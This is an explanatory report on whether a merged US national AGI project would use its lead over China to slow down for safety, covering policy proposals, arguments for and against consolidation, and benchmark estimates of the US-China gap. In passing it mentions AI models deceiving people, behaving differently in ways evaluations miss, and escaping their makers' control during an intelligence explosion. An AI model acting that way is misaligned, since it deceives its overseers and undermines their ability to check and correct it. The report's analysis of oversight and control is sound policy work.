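# Whether a Consolidated National AGI Project Would Spend Its Lead on Safety

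## What a national AGI project is and what its lead would be

A consolidated national AGI project is a proposed government-controlled programme that would absorb a country's leading AI companies and become its only developer of the most advanced systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. No country has such a project. The proposal mostly concerns the United States, where companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete to build the strongest models. Their nearest foreign rivals are Chinese.

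Supporters of a national AGI project say that merging the American labs would end the race among them and leave one project far enough ahead of China to slow down. They say the project would use that time to make superhuman systems safe before putting them to work. This argument predicts both that the project would have time to spare and that its leaders would use it for safety. The second prediction could be wrong even if the first is right, because a project with a year to spare might use it to build weapons.

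### The technical terms

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, and being able to check that it does. Singh points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that no serious ones remain. A project that slowed down "until the system is safe" would therefore have to decide for itself when to stop waiting.

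An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that would follow if AI systems did most of the research on their successors. AI companies already use their models to write code for the next model. If the models took over most of the work, each generation would arrive sooner and be better at research than the last, so the pace could keep rising. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that today's systems cannot build a successor without human involvement but may soon be able to, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He has asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help develop the next one, and compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

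A project's lead is the time its nearest rival would need to reach its present capability. Ordinarily, a six-month lead might separate two versions of a product. During an intelligence explosion, it could separate a system about as able as its makers from one they no longer understand. The same lead would therefore matter far more, whether the project wanted time to check its systems or wanted to overpower someone.

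Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that a few months at most usually separate the top American labs from each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A company that pauses alone can therefore lose its place to a domestic competitor well before any Chinese company catches up. Advocates of a merger want to remove domestic competition so that only the lead over China limits how long the project can pause.

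### Spending a lead and exploiting it

A project spends its lead when it gives up some of that time by slowing down or moving resources to safety work. If a project is eight months ahead and pauses for three while its rival continues at the same pace, it will be five months ahead when it resumes. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to concentrate on safety. The company says the pause hurt it competitively, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

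Amodei has made a similar claim for Anthropic, writing that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes this passage and partly disputes it. A commercial lead is easier to give up than a national one, because the company risks losing customers, while a national project would lose ground to a foreign state.

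To exploit a lead is to use the superior capability for military, intelligence, diplomatic or commercial advantage while rivals lack it. For example, a government whose AI found a practical way to break encryption could keep it secret and read its rivals' messages until they noticed. According to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, Anthropic publicly disclosed on 30 November 2026 that unreleased versions of its Claude model had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

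A project could do both at once, for instance by delaying its next model while intelligence officers worked with the present one. But spending uses up the lead, whereas exploitation leaves it intact, at least until the rival finds out and speeds up. Exploitation also gives the people who benefit from it a reason to want a larger lead.

The phrase "cash in" has caused some confusion because people use it in nearly opposite ways. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay made the best-known case for a government project, uses it to mean spending the lead on safety. Others use it to mean collecting the power or profit that a lead brings.

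### The forms that consolidation can take

"Nationalization" covers a wide range of arrangements. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that it begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls, the allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes, and rarely with a seizure. By that standard, he thinks the nationalization of AI has already started. The safety claim depends less on whether he is right than on what each arrangement would let a government decide.

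An equity stake gives the government a share of a company's financial returns. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, the US government put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 for about 9.9% of its stock and took no seat on the board. Kalash would make stakes in AI companies passive by having an independent public fund hold them, with its votes capped or suspended and no special power over what the models produce. Such a shareholder could not order a lab to slow down.

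A golden share lets a government veto some of a company's decisions. The U.S. government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals to give governments golden shares in AI companies, for use when public safety is under threat. Such a veto might stop a dangerous release, but it would not pool the labs' researchers or computers. Unless the government held a golden share in every leading lab, the veto would mainly help the labs not subject to it.

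Compelled contracts are a different arrangement. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise government orders. During its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon suggested that it might invoke the Act to impose its own terms for military work. Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* reports that *Fortune*'s AI editor saw this as a threat of "soft nationalization". Such a contract gives the government power over how a model is used, but not over how fast the company builds the next one, so it makes a lead easier to exploit without making a pause more likely.

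The government could also become a developer. Kim cites the Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent. The United States used this public corporation to expand public control over hydroelectric power after Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for the government's dam and factories at Muscle Shoals. The advocates Kim describes want a larger public role in computing capacity, electricity and data infrastructure, along with AI models for nuclear fusion, codebreaking and national defence. If private labs kept operating, a public corporation would be an additional competitor.

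Even public ownership would not necessarily end the domestic race. If a government owned half of every large AI company, the companies could still compete with each other. Ownership is separate from consolidation, although public debate tends to conflate them.

The claim about time for safety concerns the most centralized option in this range, a full merger of the labs under one chain of command. A single leadership would decide which models to train and when, how to divide computers between capability and safety work, and who may use the results. The government would also have to stop anyone else in the country from training frontier models, since researchers who disliked the merger could otherwise leave and start a new lab. Only a full merger removes domestic competition by its structure. Looser arrangements might also slow the pace if the government attached the right rules, and a law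 binding separate companies might do so, even without public ownership, but these are separate proposals with different weaknesses.

### Where the debate stands in December 2026

By early December 2026, no merger had happened and the US government had announced no plan for one. But officials, executives and commentators were discussing government ownership and control far more openly than a year before.

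The most quoted remark is from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Answering questions on X around the start of March, he wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, Futurism reported. He was renegotiating OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon at the time. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) attributes his answers to a belief that an elected government should prevail over unelected private companies. That is an argument about legitimacy, and Altman did not say that a government project would go more slowly or more safely, so his remark is weak support for the claim that it would.

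Others described nationalization as a penalty. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned that an industry that threatened white-collar jobs while rebuffing the military would be nationalized, and Elon Musk agreed. The journalist Kevin Roose, also quoted by Futurism, worried that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was "an early dress rehearsal" for a takeover.

In June President Trump spoke of making the public a partner in the AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared his idea with that of Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the public to own half of the largest ones. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed reports from early July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its equity. Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute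 similar stakes to a government-run fund so that the public could share in the gains, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*. Some press reports described preliminary talks between officials and both OpenAI and Anthropic, but a source familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. When *TIME* asked Trump in the autumn about taking stakes in the two companies, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape. In September he had rejected calls to slow AI development, citing competition with China.

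Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 such deals by late October, involving shares or warrants (rights to acquire shares later), at a cost of around $30 billion. Analysts told the paper that many rest on untested legal authority. In late November Trump said that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Congress may be less willing. Democrats won control of it in the midterm elections, and CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that an analyst at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, expects them to examine the equity stakes closely in 2027. The deals show that Washington is willing to become a part-owner of companies, which is a much smaller step than merging competing firms under government command.

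Calls for the larger step of public ownership came from the left. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he clarified that he wanted the government to take the companies without compensation and thought it could use the Defense Production Act to do so. In early December, Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* notes that he has also introduced a bill to create a system of public ownership.

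Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. Thierer argues that competition among many firms shows which ideas work. Under government control, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and innovation would stagnate. He would address AI's risks through broad taxes or generally applicable regulation. If he is right, merging the labs would undercut its own purpose, because a project that innovated more slowly than the separate labs had would have a shorter lead. His argument doesn't settle what officials would do with whatever lead remained.

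A second objection bears on that more directly. Kalash, who supports limited public stakes, warns that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer and regulator of the same company without firm barriers between the roles. A merged project would also make the government the developer, so officials would be judging the safety of their own work. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a related complaint that Amodei's proposals for regulation discuss at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control the kill switch. This complaint has more force against a merger, because those officials would also run the labs.

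The companies' own proposals would leave them separate. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. They want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may outstrip people. The same day, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a company's training or releases. Congress had passed no new law along these lines when Ya Libnan reprinted the Axios article on 2 December.

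Most people who want more public ownership want a share of the profits, democratic control or a check on the owners. A minority want it to buy time for alignment. If a consolidated project is created, its initial mandate might well not include slowing down.

### Why the evidence is indirect

The United States has never had a merged AGI project, so the claim that one would spend its lead on safety is a forecast about what particular officials would do. The evidence for and against it has to be indirect.

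The argument for merging comes first, since a gap in its reasoning would count against it whatever the facts. Measurements of the distance between American and Chinese models, and estimates of what a rival could do during a pause, set an upper limit on the time available. Mathematical models of races show how the number of competitors changes the incentive to cut corners, but only for players with the aims the modeller has given them. War games put people in the leader's position, though nothing real is at stake. History offers cases with real stakes, such as Britain building a new kind of battleship before the First World War, and the United States when it alone had the atomic bomb and when it later chose whether to build more powerful weapons, but it is unclear how closely battleships and bombs resemble AI. The most recent evidence is the conduct of defence agencies and AI companies up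 to late 2026, together with the rules that determine who could order a slowdown. This evidence concerns AI itself and many of the people a merged project would involve, but they work in separate organisations that still compete.

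## The argument that merging the labs would free time for safety

Supporters of a merger think that no American lab can afford to pause while the others continue, and that a single project could. At its strongest, their argument has five premises:

1. Competition among the American labs uses up the time that safety work needs.
2. Merging the labs ends that competition.
3. One well-guarded project keeps or widens the lead over China.
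4. The project's leaders would see the danger and choose to slow down.
5. China could not catch up during the delay.

If all five premises are true, the project can slow down, make its systems safe and still reach superintelligence first. Four of them are about whether the project could delay without losing its lead, and the one about its leaders is about whether they would choose to.

By definition, a merger would end competition between American companies. Everything else in the list is empirical, including whether a new rivalry would replace it. Researchers can already study how competing labs behave and how far Chinese models trail American ones, but they can judge a future project's leaders only indirectly.

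### How the project would use its lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his version of the argument in June 2024, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, and he thinks the United States may have to slow down in the middle of it. He suggests that the project could, for example, take an extra six months to get more assurance that the systems are safe, or keep going but give a large share of its computing power to alignment research.

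The longer the project's lead, the longer it could delay. Aschenbrenner contrasts a lead of two years with one of two months. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, because Americans would fear a Chinese intelligence explosion and race through their own. If the project paused for six months while China kept up its pace, a two-year lead would shrink to 18 months, and a two-month lead would turn into being four months behind. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the same pause would use up at least half of such a lead.

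Aschenbrenner makes the case for a merger in *The Project*, a later essay in the series. Private labs have commercial incentives, and he expects at least some to neglect safety in order to win, so the labs would have to coordinate before they could "spend some of our lead". He doubts that regulation could make them coordinate during an intelligence explosion, which he compares to fighting a war, because the situation would change every week and people would have to make grave decisions on ambiguous data. He imagines the labs, the large cloud companies and the government forming a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, and moving a few hundred core researchers to a secure site. The lead would disappear if China stole the models, so the government would also guard the project against Chinese spies, which he thinks a private company probably could not do.

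All of this would allow the project to slow down, but Aschenbrenner does not promise that its leaders would do so. He writes that they could give up parts of the lead "if necessary", and he is "not confident" that a government project would handle such decisions competently. He is mainly predicting that the government will take control, whether or not the result is good.

He also sees other uses for the lead. He thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could fire them. In his plan, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clearly going to win. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. He expects them to agree because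 they would know they had lost.

The project would need the same months for both the deal and the pause. If it pauses before making the offer, its victory becomes less certain and China has more reason to hold out. If it makes the offer first, it can pause more safely, but by then it may have passed the stage of the intelligence explosion at which the pause mattered. Aschenbrenner doesn't say which should come first.

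His argument against an early treaty creates another difficulty. He thinks arms control between the superpowers was stable in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. With AI, a country that broke a treaty might gain a decisive advantage within months. But if a few months can be decisive, a government that voluntarily gives up six months of its lead runs a similar risk. On his assumptions, slowing down makes sense only if the lead is much closer to two years than to two months.

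The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, developed a more specific plan for spending a lead. Marsh describes it as "Plan B", or "burn the lead", in a guest post for the group, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Without a strong international agreement, the US government would first build a lead of at least a year. It would develop the most capable AGIs that people can still control, then use up the lead while they do alignment research. It would work with other AGI projects that are willing to cooperate and sabotage those that are not, such as Chinese ones. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a similar Plan B in which the government secures a lead of one to three years, compared with two to nine months for a leading company relying on its own lead.

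These labels have since changed. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, Plan B means sabotaging China and Plan C means using some of the lead for safety, according to Timewell. The older Plan B combined the two.

A short delay looks valuable because AI could automate research. If millions of AI researchers can do years of work in a few months, a one-year lead might be enough to solve problems that would take people a decade. But people would need to trust the results. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes how the labs already hope to use AI agents to align their successors. The plan works only if each new generation stays controllable with techniques that nobody has tried on systems that capable, and if the agents are at least as good at alignment research as at making AI more capable. If they are better at making AI more capable,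 a one-year lead improves safety less than its length suggests.

Marsh himself ranks Plan B well below an agreement with China to slow down under mutual verification. He sees no good way out of the race that Plan B would intensify. The United States might impose its will on the rest of the world, or hand power to possibly misaligned AI systems. China might escalate towards war before either happened. The two countries could still make a deal, but verifying it would be harder after both had spent years building chips. Marsh allows that a "Manhattan Project for AI" could reduce competition among American labs, but he is not optimistic that it would solve alignment, especially if its leaders did not make alignment a priority. Plan B therefore assumes, without giving a reason, that the leaders of a national project would want to spend the lead on safety.

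In a report from the company Gladstone AI, Jeremie and Edouard Harris come closer to describing how such a project might operate. They interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They want leaders responsible for strategy, security and AI control to sign off jointly on risky training runs. An official with authority across the project would watch for loss of control. The project would also need the power to halt development if its security failed, if controlling superintelligence looked too difficult, or if oversight was breaking down.

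Yet Harris and Harris also write that caution has to be balanced with an "imperative for speed". They want the project to turn new capabilities quickly into offensive operations that slow China down, and they see no version of the project without such operations. They argue that using the lead this way also helps safety, because it extends the lead and gives researchers more time to learn how to control a superintelligence. They leave the balance between speed and caution to "competent operators" who can see all the relevant factors, so their whole argument depends on those people judging it correctly.

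### Whether a merger would end the domestic race

Some testimony suggests that competition makes American labs less careful. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that OpenAI's leaders knew China had probably penetrated the company, but that better security would make them fall behind in the race to AGI. He stressed that this was his guess. Many other insiders doubted that their managers would act on signs that a model was deceiving people, particularly under pressure to release new capabilities. These are the opinions of anonymous employees, and those who agree to speak to outside investigators may be more worried than their colleagues.

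Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the effects of a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they call a rough research note. They accept that a merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but give three reasons why the reduction might be small.

The simplest objection is that teams inside the project could race one another. Two groups might compete for computing power or for the right to train the next flagship model, and each would have an incentive to play down problems in its own work. A supporter of the merger can answer that such teams have a common boss. A company that pauses cannot stop a competitor from continuing, but a project director can order both teams to stop, and neither will go bankrupt. This is a good answer as long as the director wants to stop them, and the project's financing could discourage that. Harris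 and Harris doubt that the government could pay for everything, and the best solution they heard was to let private investors profit from some of the models. Those investors would still want the next model soon, even with no other American lab to beat.

Hadshar and Davidson also argue that the government could reduce racing by regulating several labs. For example, it could require labs to get a central body's approval before training any significantly more capable system. Every lab would then face the same delay, so none would lose its place by waiting. But Aschenbrenner argues that rules would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. There is also little sign of such rules. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, finds no meaningful regulation of either the race among companies or the race between superpowers.

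Hadshar and Davidson concede that good regulation is hard and that, without a merger, it may fail to reduce the racing. But they add that a good merger and good regulation both require a competent government. It is therefore unfair to compare a merged project under wise officials with separate labs under incompetent ones. A government that could recognise when to pause and enforce that pause inside its own project might also be able to enforce it on three or four companies. A merger has the advantage mainly when the decision must be made too quickly or too secretly for a regulator to handle.

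Finally, they argue that rivalry can sometimes reward safety. Competing labs examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible, and customers may pay for a safer product if they can tell the difference. But customers never see a model that a lab uses only to build its successor, and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that catastrophic risks could arise during training or internal use, before any release. Commercial pressure to be safe would therefore be weakest during an intelligence explosion. Scrutiny by rival experts might still help, but a merger would remove it.

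### Whether the lead over China would last through a delay

Pooling the labs' computers should speed up American development. Forethought argues that going faster early on could reduce racing overall, because a project with a larger lead can slow down later and still stay ahead. Supporters of a merger rely on this argument, but it works only if the extra speed increases the lead and the leaders do slow down later.

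Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would necessarily increase the lead. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less than several companies. China might merge its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to hold the Americans back by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The project could not avoid this by staying secret. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that its energy use would reveal it. Harris and Harris expect China to speed up and to attempt sabotage from the start, though they think China is already pushing so hard that it may have little room to push harder. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a shortage of computing power could keep China from responding in kind, in which case a merger would increase the lead.

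China's response also affects how much of its lead the project would keep after a pause. If a project with a 12-month lead stops for six months and China continues at its old pace, six months of lead remain. If the merger has prompted China to work 50% faster, China makes what would have been nine months of progress at the old pace, and only three months' worth of lead remains. A merger that provoked such a response could leave the project less able to pause than the leading lab was before the merger.

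Theft could eliminate the lead. Harris and Harris write that the United States has no real lead until it secures its labs, because China can take what the labs discover. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help. But Forethought notes that the project would also be a more tempting target, and that a very large one might have more buildings and people to protect than the separate labs did. The government could also secure several companies or require them to secure themselves. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why that should fail, though they say they are not security experts and list this among the ways they could be wrong.

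A longer lead does not require a merger. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead over China to allow more time to manage risks. A supporter of the merger would reply that competing labs would use up whatever time such policies gained. That depends on whether rules could restrain the labs.

### Whether the leaders would choose to slow down

Hadshar and Davidson warn that if the United States creates the project partly to reach AGI before China, slowing down at the crucial time could become politically harder, even with a larger lead. Officials who had asked Congress for huge sums to win a race would have to explain why they were slowing down.

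The proposals so far make that worry realistic. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks an American project's ultimate goal would probably be to reach AGI before the country's adversaries. She quotes a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aschenbrenner similarly says the project's future head would have "to build AGI, and to build it fast", while rapidly remaking the American armed forces. The industry has promoted the same idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the chief executive of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

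Supporters of a merger can reasonably reply that an AI system its makers cannot control is no victory over China, and that officials who want a dependable weapon have their own reasons to make sure it obeys. Harris and Harris write that a strategic capability is useless if it behaves unpredictably. The leaders of a merged project would also see both the test results and the intelligence on China, which no company can do today. Some of their staff would probably press them to be careful. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. They wanted the government to do this through international coordination, so their letter is evidence of concern about speed but not of support for a merger.

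This reply is most convincing if the danger is obvious. Harris and Harris expect that signs of losing control could be ambiguous and easy to dismiss, and that the race with China would tempt people into superficial fixes. Aschenbrenner imagines a case in which the alignment measurements are unclear and a three-month delay before the next training run would give more confidence, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model and begun its own intelligence explosion. He asks what the leaders should do and does not answer. Reasonable officials could decide that the certain loss of three months was worse than a danger they could not measure, even if they cared about safety as much as any lab does.

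Supporters could try to set rules in advance for when the project must pause. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a merger is desirable, proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding power over new training runs. Development would have to stop at defined levels of risk, and the project would need to show that it was safe before continuing. She also wants its leaders to keep open the option of abandoning a fast route to AGI. Such rules would make a pause less dependent on one person's courage, but the government would have to keep them even when it had strong reasons to drop them. Hadshar and Davidson, writing about checks on a single project in general, observe that these would be a matter of policy rather than competitive survival, so the project could more easily go back on them.

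If the labs merged, there would be no rival at the frontier, and fewer independent experts would have the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice. This concentration of power is the main reason Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect very unclear. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thought the risk was much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for more time, provided they had good reason to believe the project would use that time for safety.

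## How large the American lead is and how much delay it could pay for

A national project could slow down without being overtaken only for as long as its lead lasted. By most measurements from 2026, American models are roughly four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. American labs are much closer to one another, sometimes only weeks apart.

### The lead over Chinese models

Much of the evidence compares closed models with open-weight ones. Developers publish the trained parameters of open-weight models, so anyone with enough computing power can run them, but keep those of closed models private. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored models using an index that combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured how long it had been since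 the world's best model last scored no higher than the best open-weight model available that day. The lag averaged four months.

That figure depends on a generous definition of "no better". The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If they had required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag would have been six months. For example, the best open model at the end of May, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. The first model to beat that score, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had been released a little over six months earlier.

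The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models on hacking. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as a Claude model from February. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a Claude model from the previous November. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

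The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag in the spring, judging that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had then tested, was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). Its method comes from the statistics of exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared the American and Chinese trends.

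DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had built and never published, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the unpublished test is probably the better guide. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which may exaggerate the gap on private tests.

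By July the lag looked shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched an American one released six months earlier overall, and one released four months earlier on hacking. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests of many kinds.

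Other reports suggested that the lead had almost gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. But a week after K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) reported that it was far behind on hacking. It failed to gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any of 41 tests, while the best American models did so in about 20. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind on a benchmark called LiveBench, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). However, a gap in scores doesn't show how far behind a model is in time. When several models are near the top of a test, the last few points may take months to gain, or the test may no longer distinguish the models at all.

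### Why the measured gap may be too small

The gap between open and closed models approximates the gap between China and the United States because the best open models are Chinese. The match is imperfect, since American companies also publish open models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. This made little difference in the spring of 2026, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max came out on the same day as the open Kimi K2.6 and scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's index. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the gap between open and closed models would overstate the American lead.

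A separate comparison by country avoids this problem. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Both comparisons leave out models that nobody outside a lab can test. Epoch AI notes that leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate may be too low. Release dates can also understate the lead, because a model may have existed for months before it came out. If an American lab tests a finished model for three months before release and a Chinese lab tests one for a month, their release dates will make the American lead look two months shorter than it is. A merged project would have every American lab's unreleased work, and its real lead would depend on the best of it.

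The lead can also grow suddenly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance. UK AISI warns that its four-to-seven-month estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

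### The gap between American labs

The scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table also give a rough estimate of how far apart the American labs are. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Over the next 42 weeks, to 28 May 2026, six newer releases took the top score, an average of one every seven weeks. Two of these, GPT-5.3 Codex in February and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, replaced another OpenAI model at the top. The other four moved first place back and forth between Google and OpenAI, so the leading company changed about every ten and a half weeks.

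The companies' leads varied widely in length. OpenAI stayed ahead for more than three months after releasing GPT-5. Google then held first place for 23 days in late 2025 and for two weeks in February 2026. OpenAI took it back on 5 March and still held it 12 weeks later. Some of these changes may be noise, because the top two scores were often less than a point apart and each had an uncertainty of around ten points. But if the scores cannot reliably separate the labs, that also suggests the labs are close.

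This supports part of the case for a merger. A lab that paused for three months in this period would probably have lost its place to an American competitor, but a merged project with a four-to-eight-month lead over China would still have been one to five months ahead after the same pause.

### What a six-month pause would cost

Let *L* be the project's lead in months, *P* the length of its pause in months, and *r* the rival's speed during the pause as a fraction of its earlier speed. The lead after the pause is *L* − *rP*. If the project has a four-month lead and pauses for six months, a rival that keeps its speed will be two months ahead when the pause ends. The two would be level if the rival slowed down by a third. If the lead is eight months, as CAISI estimates, the project would still be two months ahead after the same pause, even if the rival kept its speed.

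The result changes with the length of the lead and with how the rival makes progress. For a six-month pause, in months of progress at the rival's earlier speed:

| What the rival does | Project starts four months ahead | Project starts two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | Rival 2 months ahead | Project 18 months ahead |
| Slows to half speed | Project 1 month ahead | Project 21 months ahead |
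| Keeps its speed until it draws level, then slows to half speed because it has nothing left to copy | Rival 1 month ahead | Project 18 months ahead |
| Steals the leader's model on the first day, then keeps its speed | Rival 6 months ahead | Rival 6 months ahead |

China's progress may depend partly on copying. Chinese labs can train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) claims that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House's science adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If these claims are right, American labs have shortened their measured lead by selling access to their best systems. A project that kept its models secret could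 slow China down and lengthen its lead. If half of China's progress came from copying and the copying stopped, a four-month lead would become an eight-month one, since China would take twice as long to cover the same distance.

Nobody has shown that the share is close to half, and the project would lose income by withholding its models. But the lead may grow even without a merger. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens export controls and cracks down on distillation. A project with a nine-month lead could pause for six months and still be three months ahead.

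If China stole the project's best model, the size of the original lead would no longer matter, and every month of pause would put the project further behind. China might build on the stolen model slowly because it has less computing power for AI. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much. But even at half the project's normal pace, China would be three months ahead after a six-month pause.

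Current leads are well short of the year or more that Greenblatt's and Marsh's versions of Plan B require. A merged project would first have to widen its lead, and the people running it might see how small the lead is as a reason not to slow down at all. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

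### What a few months might buy

Some safety work takes only weeks. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro a week after the model came out, and its preliminary results on Kimi K3, produced with the British institute, also took a week. That speed limited the testing, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from a single benchmark. A three-month pause would allow far more testing than either model received. But these evaluations mainly measure what a model can do and whether it refuses dangerous requests, rather than whether it is aligned. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If an American model had faults of that kind, more rounds of the same tests might not find them.

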